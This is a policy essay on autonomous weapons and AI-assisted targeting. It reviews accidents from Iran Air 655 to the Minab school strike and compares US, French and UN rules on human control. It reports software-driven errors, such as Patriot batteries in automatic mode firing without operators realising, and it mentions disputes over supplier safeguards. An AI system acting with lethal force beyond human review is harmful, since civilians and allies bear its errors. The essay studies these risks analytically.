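The crew didn't know what the aircraft was or what its pilot intended, and nobody answered their radio warnings. People made every important decision. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed the readings, and sailors interpreted them. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch less than four minutes after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat.

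The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors had told Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought stress had probably led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), later inquiries, including one by Newsweek, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

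Aegis measured Flight 655 correctly but could still have misidentified it. Its accurate data therefore do not show that the machine should have made the decision. If the Navy had given Aegis a simple rule to fire on any aircraft that leaves a military airfield, approaches the ship and ignores warnings, it would also have destroyed Flight 655.

Leaving the decision with Rogers and having the computer check what the crew told him would probably have helped more. Fitts's team had suggested in 1951 that machines could monitor people, which would have suited this case well. A warning that the reported descent contradicted the radar would have given Rogers a reason to doubt the report.

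In the four-stage model, this kind of decision belongs to an experienced person. The experienced captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was no threat. But Sides was not in a gun battle, so the difference may be due as much to workload as to skill.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurds in northern Iraq. They mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. All 26 people on board died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish personnel.

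The fighter pilots were uncertain only about whose helicopters these were. They queried the helicopters electronically, but the Black Hawks were transmitting the wrong code for that area. The pilots then flew past to look, but saw them only briefly and at high speed. The Black Hawks also carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot called them Hinds. The second pilot replied with a phrase that meant only that two helicopters were in sight, but the lead pilot took it as agreement.

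Controllers aboard an American radar aircraft, an AWACS, were supervising the zone. One of them had given the Black Hawks permission to enter it, but Cummings recounts in Technology and Society that the controller talking to the F-15s never received that information.

One government investigation counted 130 human errors that helped to cause the shootdown. The number depends on how finely the investigators divided up events, so it can't be compared with a count from another accident. But such a high count makes it hard to blame the pilots alone. If each error was a cause, correcting any one of many might have saved the helicopters.

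Cummings classes this engagement as highly uncertain because the target was moving, unknown and apparently hostile, and the pilots had little time. That fairly describes what the pilots faced, but the people on the AWACS collectively had almost no uncertainty. How uncertain a decision is depends on who is making it and what others have told them. A computer that showed every cleared aircraft on the screens of everyone controlling or flying fighters would have been more useful than an answer to whether a person or a machine was better at recognising helicopters, which a designer who saw only the pilots' view might ask. Sharing a list is a very simple rule-based task, and it would have removed most of the need for expert judgment.

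### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided weapons. Three Chinese journalists died and more than 20 people were injured. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply building about 500 yards away.

When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, people had chosen the target well in advance, and the weapons only had to steer to a set of coordinates, which they did accurately. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that July that staff had used an unsuitable method to work out the intended building's position from its street address. The reviews that should have caught the mistake relied on databases that still showed the embassy at its old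 address. Tenet also said that one intelligence officer had doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. This is the American government's official explanation, and China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

Cummings compares the embassy bombing with the Black Hawk shootdown to argue that militaries should treat the two kinds of mission differently. In 2019 she wanted people to stay in control when the target was moving and unknown. For a building at a known location, she thought the human decision that mattered was approving the target, so she proposed certifying targets before launch.

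The strike on the embassy went wrong because planners had much less reason to be sure what stood at the target than that the bombs would land where they aimed them, which was almost certain. A building's use can change, and so can the occupant listed in a database. Cummings writes in Technology and Society that the embassy *should* have been a fairly low-uncertainty engagement. Cummings also writes that weapons of this kind err only when a person enters the wrong information or picks the wrong target, and those two errors account for the whole accident.

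The missing fact in Belgrade was also easy to find. Diplomats and journalists had visited the embassy, and people in the neighbourhood could have pointed to it. The planners felt certain because several reviews had agreed, but the reviews had relied on the same outdated records, so their agreement added little evidence. This resembles the ensemble of models that all output the same confident answer because none has learned the relevant feature.

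A machine given the same databases in 1999 could not have done much better. A different division of work among people might have helped, such as a rule that an officer's recorded doubt stops a strike until somebody resolves it. The delay would have done little harm, since a supply building would still have been there a day later.

### Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq

Of these cases, the Patriot accidents are the clearest examples of a machine making the original mistake. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two accidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting no one.

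The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered models from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. The battery also lacked its normal communications, which made it harder for the crew to get a wider picture of the air traffic.

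The board reported that the crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. The army had more or less taught the crew automation bias, which people usually show despite their instructions.

The F/A-18 shootdown involved a different kind of failure. The software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode, so this let it fire. On this account, a person took the last step without realising that it was the decision to attack.

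Both errors resemble the earlier example of the software that flagged civilian trucks. The designers had tuned Patriot's rules for one mix of objects, but the army used them in another, where nearly all the aircraft were friendly because Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion. The fixed rules made Patriot's behaviour repeatable but did not enable its crews to foresee it.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq and recommended more operator involvement and control. The British board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But a crew that waits a minute when the target is a real anti-radiation missile may die. More human control would have helped most if the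 crew had also had a way to check the software, such as a working link to other units.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage from such failures depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system keeps failing before a person can correct it. A person who approves each shot can stop after the first mistake, while a fully autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons with the same fault might do so at the same time.

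The Patriot record partly supports this. No battery kept firing at friendly aircraft, and people were able to intervene after each accident. Yet ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a second battery shot down another friendly aircraft, an F/A-18, because the army had not corrected the faults the two batteries shared. In the second battery, a human in the chain of command did not work as Scharre's fail-safe, and could hardly have done so if the officer did not know the system was about to fire.

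### Gaza: reported review times and error rates

Most published numbers on Israel's targeting software come from journalists' sources. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to a militant group. They said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

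One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The sources said the army adopted the program widely after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military was describing its own conduct, and no outside investigator has published the records needed to settle the dispute.

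If the officers' account is right, the short review would have caught very few errors. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100, of whom ten (an invented number) are women. An officer who checks only for sex removes those ten and formally approves the other 990, including 90 who were wrongly marked. The error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 9, because the officer has tested just one of the many ways a name could be wrong.

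The 90 per cent figure also depends on how broadly the staff defined a militant and on whether they had better evidence than the software did. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the software may have been more or less accurate after the sample, so a 10 per cent error rate does not imply that 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly killed. The figure doesn't include bystanders either. An attack on a correctly identified militant at home can kill a whole family, and more accurate identification would not prevent those deaths.

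### Ukraine: a person picks the target and the drone finishes the attack

Many Ukrainian drones use a different division of work. An operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object and steers the drone into it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the link over the last few hundred metres.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures draw heavily on what people in Ukraine's drone programme told researchers, so they are closer to makers' and users' statements than to official test results. The improvement is large even if the figures are a little generous, and it is plausible because steering towards a visible object provides constant feedback.

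A higher hit rate does not mean that more of the targets were the right ones. If an operator marks a farm lorry by mistake, better guidance makes the drone more likely to destroy it. The operator also gives up the chance to turn the drone away in the last seconds, although a jammed link would already have removed that chance. If the operator has identified the target well, letting the machine guide the drone in those seconds seems sensible, because the machine is good at guidance and the situation has little time to change.

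Finding the target is harder to automate. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. This is a developer's account of conditions at the front, without details of which software was tested or how.

The same article cites official Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the American military's targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time, so they still got about one object in six wrong. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't show how accurate Maven is in 2026, but they are a rare example of a military measuring people and software on the same task.

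### AI-supported targeting against Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System, a later version of Maven made by Palantir, when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The system combines more than 150 sources of data to help staff find and prioritise targets and plan strikes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, and 13,000 within a month.

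A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. People could spend longer than that on each one, because staff prepared the list in advance and many people worked on it at once. But preparation had also become much faster. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

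The military says that people still made the decisions. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article republished by NDTV, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true even if the people deciding had little opportunity to disagree with what they saw. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. He also warned that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects.

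### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, though nobody has published a final count.

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has released no findings, so there is no official American conclusion about the cause or about AI. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said officials planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. O'Connor reports that the report was still unreleased on 26 November. Egypt Independent reports that one official gave a less political reason for the delay, saying the failures went back years and involved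 several layers of possible missteps.

A United Nations fact-finding mission published conclusions in September, and The Times of Israel's *UN mission* and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* summarise them. Almost everything else about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The school building was the intended point of impact, and no missile had strayed | Official finding of the UN mission |
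| The US had failed to update its targeting databases and confirm that the building was military | Official finding of the UN mission |
| An analyst noticed changes at the site by 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database | Journalists' sources |
| Pressure to finish the target list quickly contributed to the error | Journalists' sources |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information | Journalists' sources |
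| Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site | Journalists' sources |
| There is no evidence that Maven was at fault, and its maker is not responsible for the underlying data | Maker's statement (Palantir) |

The UN mission used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. It based its report on 73 interviews, as well as images and expert advice. It noted that a wall had separated the school from a naval base since 2016, and that the school had murals, signs and playgrounds visible to the public. The mission judged the failure to verify the target to be more than negligence and the strike to be a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected the report. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) considers that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

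No published evidence shows that software chose the school by itself. According to people involved in the Pentagon's review, the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude or any other model made the error about the school.

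The officials' complaint about overreliance and Palantir's defence are compatible. Maven may have done everything its contract required while some staff believed it did more. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, and that users often understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. If so, staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had left to the government, and nobody did it. Asking whether a person or a machine had the task misses the possibility that neither had it.

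Minab closely resembles Belgrade. In both cases the target was a fixed building, the weapon was accurate, the database was years out of date, and somebody in the intelligence system had noticed a problem. In July, US senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary why the site had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning, and whether formal procedures existed for reviewing a target once somebody raised a concern. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a delayed move between two intelligence databases, both run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is an old kind of administrative failure that can happen without AI.

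AI could still have made the failure more likely to cause deaths. Someone spending hours on a list might have opened a recent satellite image, although nobody can know whether that would have happened here. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies current tasks can speed up such errors.

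A different use of the software might also have saved the children. A program could compare each target's classification with recent images and public maps, and send any contradiction to a person. Targeting experts suggested something similar in the article that NDTV republished. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. That doesn't show how many errors it misses. But checking thousands of old records against new pictures is tedious work that people do badly under time pressure, and today's image-recognition models should be able to spot a playground.

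### Why accidents cannot give error rates

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how often something went wrong and how often it could have. Accident reports cover only some of the errors and usually omit the number of opportunities for error. The Patriot record is unusual because the Defense Science Board's task force published figures for both. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. They also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

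Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to a pilot judging the danger of flying near a Patriot, and the second to a commander deciding how far to trust a battery that is about to fire. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the second precisely. Neither figure includes every time the software misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire. The F-16 incident probably became known only because the pilot fired at the battery.

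Leaving out these near misses makes human supervision look worse than it is. Suppose that software recommends 10,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and that operators catch 90 of the wrong ones. Human approval has stopped nine errors out of ten, but ten wrongful strikes still follow. Investigators who study only those ten will find that a person approved the machine's mistake every time, and might conclude that human approval is worthless. The operators may also have rejected hundreds of genuine targets, which would count against them, but investigators would miss this too because they do not examine strikes that did not happen.

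Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of mistakes. When a strike hits an airliner, an embassy or a school, there are records to examine, and foreign governments or journalists want answers. If a missile kills a man in a truck whom software wrongly labelled a fighter, the military may count the strike as a success. Dividing the one confirmed error in Minab by 13,000 targets would therefore give a meaningless error rate that is far too low. The UN mission also classed a second strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, as indiscriminate, though the United States denies carrying it out.

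People made the main errors over the Gulf and northern Iraq and in Belgrade, but they also made almost all the decisions at the time, so these accidents don't show whether people or machines are more reliable. To compare the two fairly, a military would have to record how each performed on similar targets, including the recommendations that operators rejected.

It would then have to check a random sample of strikes afterwards, not only the ones that drew complaints. If one strike in 100 were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors. So finding no errors in 300 strikes would be fairly good evidence of a rate below 1 per cent, provided the checkers could find out who and what had been hit. They often can't do this from the air, and enemy territory is hard to visit.

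Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the answer afterwards, not whether a person or a machine made the decision. A military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Checking takes staff, and people with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that the civilian-harm team at the command that attacked Minab had shrunk from ten people to one.

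## What governments require of the human role

Governments publish rules for autonomous weapons more readily than records of how the weapons perform. Some of these rules bind officials, while others only describe what a government intends to do or believes it already does. Officials often promise that humans will stay in control, but neither the main American directive nor the text that a United Nations expert group agreed on in September 2026 appears to require a person to approve every strike.

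### The American directive

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces American policy to Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It doesn't define "appropriate". It also doesn't generally require a human in the loop, which would rule out weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and it sets out how officials can approve such weapons.

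The requirement is mostly about design. A weapon can be designed to allow human judgment even if its operator has ten seconds, no independent evidence, and little chance to use that judgment. Commanders have a separate duty to use weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. But the directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and no maximum number of targets per operator, both of which the experiments on operators suggest matter a great deal.

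The directive's limits on the weapon are more specific. A weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get input from an operator. This nearly makes the human role depend on uncertainty, because a short flight over a small area leaves less room for things to change after the last human decision. But the commander chooses the limits, and the directive sets no maximum. A commander who allowed 15 minutes for the attack on the rocket launcher would have complied even if the bus full of evacuees had broken down beside the launcher in the fourteenth minute.

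The weapon must also stay within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include having no civilians nearby. A weapon can use a clock and a satellite receiver to detect that it has run out of time or left its area. Detecting that civilians have arrived is much harder, so the weapon is most likely to miss breaches of the most important limits.

The directive relies on testing to deal with this. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, such as disguising their guns. Before the military can field a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Speed matters because uncorrected faults led to the second Patriot shootdown in 2003.

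The directive calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. It states that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, which is reasonable because the deferral rule also counts the loss from sparing a real threat. The directive contains no figures, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the figures, if they exist, are recorded elsewhere.

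### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The table applies the directive's categories to weapons like those in earlier examples.

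| Weapon and intended use | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Missile that attacks a building an operator has selected | Not needed |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed warship against missiles | Not needed |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against drones | Not needed |
| Supervised gun that defends a base by firing at people | Needed twice |
| Drone that searches a town for enemy vehicles and attacks them without asking | Needed twice |
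| Software that recommends targets but isn't part of a weapon | Directive doesn't apply |

The exemptions for defensive guns cover only materiel targets (equipment, not people), and an operator must be able to intervene. For crewed ships and occupied bases, the attack must also be too urgent or too large for people to handle alone. This gives the machine more freedom when time is short, whether or not the situation is clear. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt, because the exemption depends on the military's intended use of the weapon, but Patriot batteries deployed to stop missiles also shot down crewed aircraft in 2003.

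Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, but they can skip the review in which senior officials consider whether the next war will resemble the tests. Weapons that do need approval must go through this review again if their algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, because the old approval no longer covers them. This requirement may be the directive's best way of handling uncertainty, because it makes people reconsider a weapon when past tests stop being a good guide, although it depends on someone recognising that the change is substantial.

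The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying Congress when the Pentagon grants such a waiver. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little publicly about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the reviews are or whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

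### A revision that is overdue

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had published no new version by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that the Russian-language outlet RTVI relayed in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). There was still no public sign of one in early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

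The memorandum suggests what a new version might emphasise. The government wants AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that respects the chain of command. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor with a veto would meet this definition, but so might an officer who discovers a wrongful strike the next morning and has the software changed. "Robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. That concerns uncertainty, but the memorandum doesn't connect it to how much a person should decide.

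The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum, and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The omission is weak evidence that the new directive will drop the phrase, because the memorandum covers every national security use of AI, from intelligence to hiring, and leaves the details of weapons policy to the Pentagon.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version speeds up fielding, shortens testing, or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Patriot accidents support the worry about allies, since all three people who died were American or British aircrew.

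The government has also tried to stop suppliers from setting limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Pentagon policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling or blocking AI systems their missions depend on.

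There is a reasonable argument for letting governments, rather than suppliers, decide how these weapons are used. A military can't plan around a tool that its maker might switch off, and voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But this leaves the human role to be determined by the law and the government's own rules, the most important of which is now awaiting revision.

### What officials say and what projects do

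The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, but a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be accurate, since the official is describing current practice. Neither statement creates a duty to keep a person in the loop. The Pentagon could change its practice without violating the directive, and the scope of the official's assurance depends on which decisions count as "critical".

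The doctrine also ties the human role to progress in technology rather than to the situation. Under the four-stage model, AI might initiate routine actions while a person still initiated the ambiguous ones, on the same day and with the same software. If people generally moved from initiating actions to monitoring them, the change would affect both kinds. It would also give people more supervisory work, and in experiments people doing such work often become distracted or too ready to agree with the system.

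On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment.

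The GAO asked how the projects followed six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill more.

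These findings don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The principles are separate from the directive, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why officials didn't know about monitoring. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also too few to show how common the problems are. Still, the directive's plan for dealing with changed conditions depends on monitoring, which is easier to build in early than to add later.

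### How France differs

France's policy sounds much stricter. Rabechault and Zamora report in *'A moral red line'?* that it bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems", permits "partially autonomous" ones, and insists that a human remain in the decision-making loop. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, of the French defence ministry's AI agency, said that a commander always exercises "appropriate control", whose scope depends on how critical the system is and on its operating context.

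France sets a limit that the United States does not, but it uses the same flexible adjective to describe human control of the weapons it still allows. A commander could exercise that control by choosing an area and switching the weapon on, without approving each target. In that case, a "partially autonomous" French weapon might behave much like an autonomous American one.

The French version names two factors, criticality and context, that should change the amount of control. Criticality seems to cover how serious a mistake would be, which is missing from Cummings's diagram. Context could include uncertainty, but it could also include urgency, and the two often call for opposite changes in control. A commander would need the policy's help when an attack is both urgent and uncertain.

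### The text that the UN experts agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a set of "elements" that a future agreement could contain. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries took part in the consensus. The elements are not binding, and Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, stressed that they leave open what kind of instrument might follow, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

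The group first had to settle which weapons it was discussing. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that the description depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The American exemptions, by contrast, depend on intended use. An anti-missile gun that can select and engage targets by itself, with lethal effects, would fall within the group's description even if sailors always aimed it themselves.

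In den Bosch also explained how the description applies to weapons that attack a group of targets. A weapon falls outside it if the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation, and inside it if they have named only a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects in the area belong to that class. The Pentagon separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same way. Both rules depend on how much people decided before launch, and neither limits how long those decisions remain valid, so both are hard to apply when tanks scatter between the order and the drones' arrival.

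The elements also cover precautions throughout a weapon's life, responsibility for its use, and the human role. The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that in January the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that the phrase might add to existing law.

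By September, "human judgment and control" had become "control and human judgment", a change that delegates argued about at length in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel had objected that the original phrase, as a single idea, encourages people to imagine someone continuously controlling the weapon. It also wanted to count judgment exercised through design, planning, operating limits and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain agreed with the change, arguing that direct human control is only one way a state keeps its forces within the law, and that focusing too much on a single moment would miss the others.

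This is close to Cummings's certification before launch and has the same weakness when something unforeseen happens. Bangladesh worried that human involvement could become remote or procedural if the wording let people exercise control "directly or indirectly".

Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The example supports an exception for air defence better than it supports dropping the requirement for every weapon, because air defence is the easiest case for autonomy. An operator has plenty of time to intervene when a drone circles a town for an hour, at least while the communications link works.

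### What disappeared on the last day

Sources told The Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards in the last 15 hours or so of the talks. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) lists among them a provision on ethics and requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify any target identified by AI before a strike. According to RTVI, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and amendments came too fast for small delegations to follow. The American and Russian governments did not answer the Post's questions. Austria, which wanted stronger rules, complained publicly that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

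The verification requirement attracted the most attention. It would have been close to a general human-in-the-loop rule, and it is unclear how a ship's anti-missile gun could have complied. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigns for a treaty, told the group that existing law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

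If that is right, losing "predictably" may matter more, because a commander who doesn't know what the weapon will do controls very little by deciding before launch. In den Bosch described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea but is weaker, since a commander could understand that a weapon behaves erratically in towns.

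Delegates also disagreed about limits on targets, area and duration, the measures that would most closely tie the human role to uncertainty. The Red Cross wanted these limits to be a compulsory minimum and noted that the draft set no maximum area or time. It also asked for a limit on the number of attacks. Canada regarded these limits as options that depend on context rather than a set of obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law. A text that both Turkey and the Red Cross can accept probably does little to change the amount of human control.

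### Should the rules be binding?

According to the Lithuanian broadcaster TV3's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*, the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, ban those designed or used to attack people directly, and restrict the rest. The first ban is about uncertainty, but the second would apply even to a weapon that identified soldiers perfectly.

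One of its proposed restrictions would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and exclude those that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. This helps deal with uncertainty, because an object in the second group can stop being military while the weapon is on its way, as when fighters leave a house and a family moves back in. Under this rule, the machine would have to recognise an object, a task engineers can test, and people would judge what a building is being used for.

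Other supporters of a treaty give different reasons. Austria wants legal clarity because many national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama thinks that without human control, it would be hard to establish who is responsible for a war crime. The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless governments prohibit such weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

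Russia says that international humanitarian law already applies in full, that it has seen no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also claims that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm from attacks. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding document. In a speech to the UN on 22 September, Trump rejected what he called attempts at "globalist" control of AI.

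Existing law applies, but the duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how large an area a drone may search or how long after launch an approval remains valid. Somebody has to set these limits, and if each state does so privately, nobody else can judge whether they are reasonable. Russia's claim about reduced harm might be correct for some weapons, but checking it requires error rates that militaries rarely collect and almost never publish.

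Opponents of a treaty make a better argument when they say it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell how carefully an officer looked at a screen, and a software update could remove a weapon's limits overnight. This is a reason to prefer rules about targets, area and duration to rules about the quality of human judgment, because investigators could check the former against records. It is a weaker argument against having any new rules, because existing law is at least as hard to enforce.

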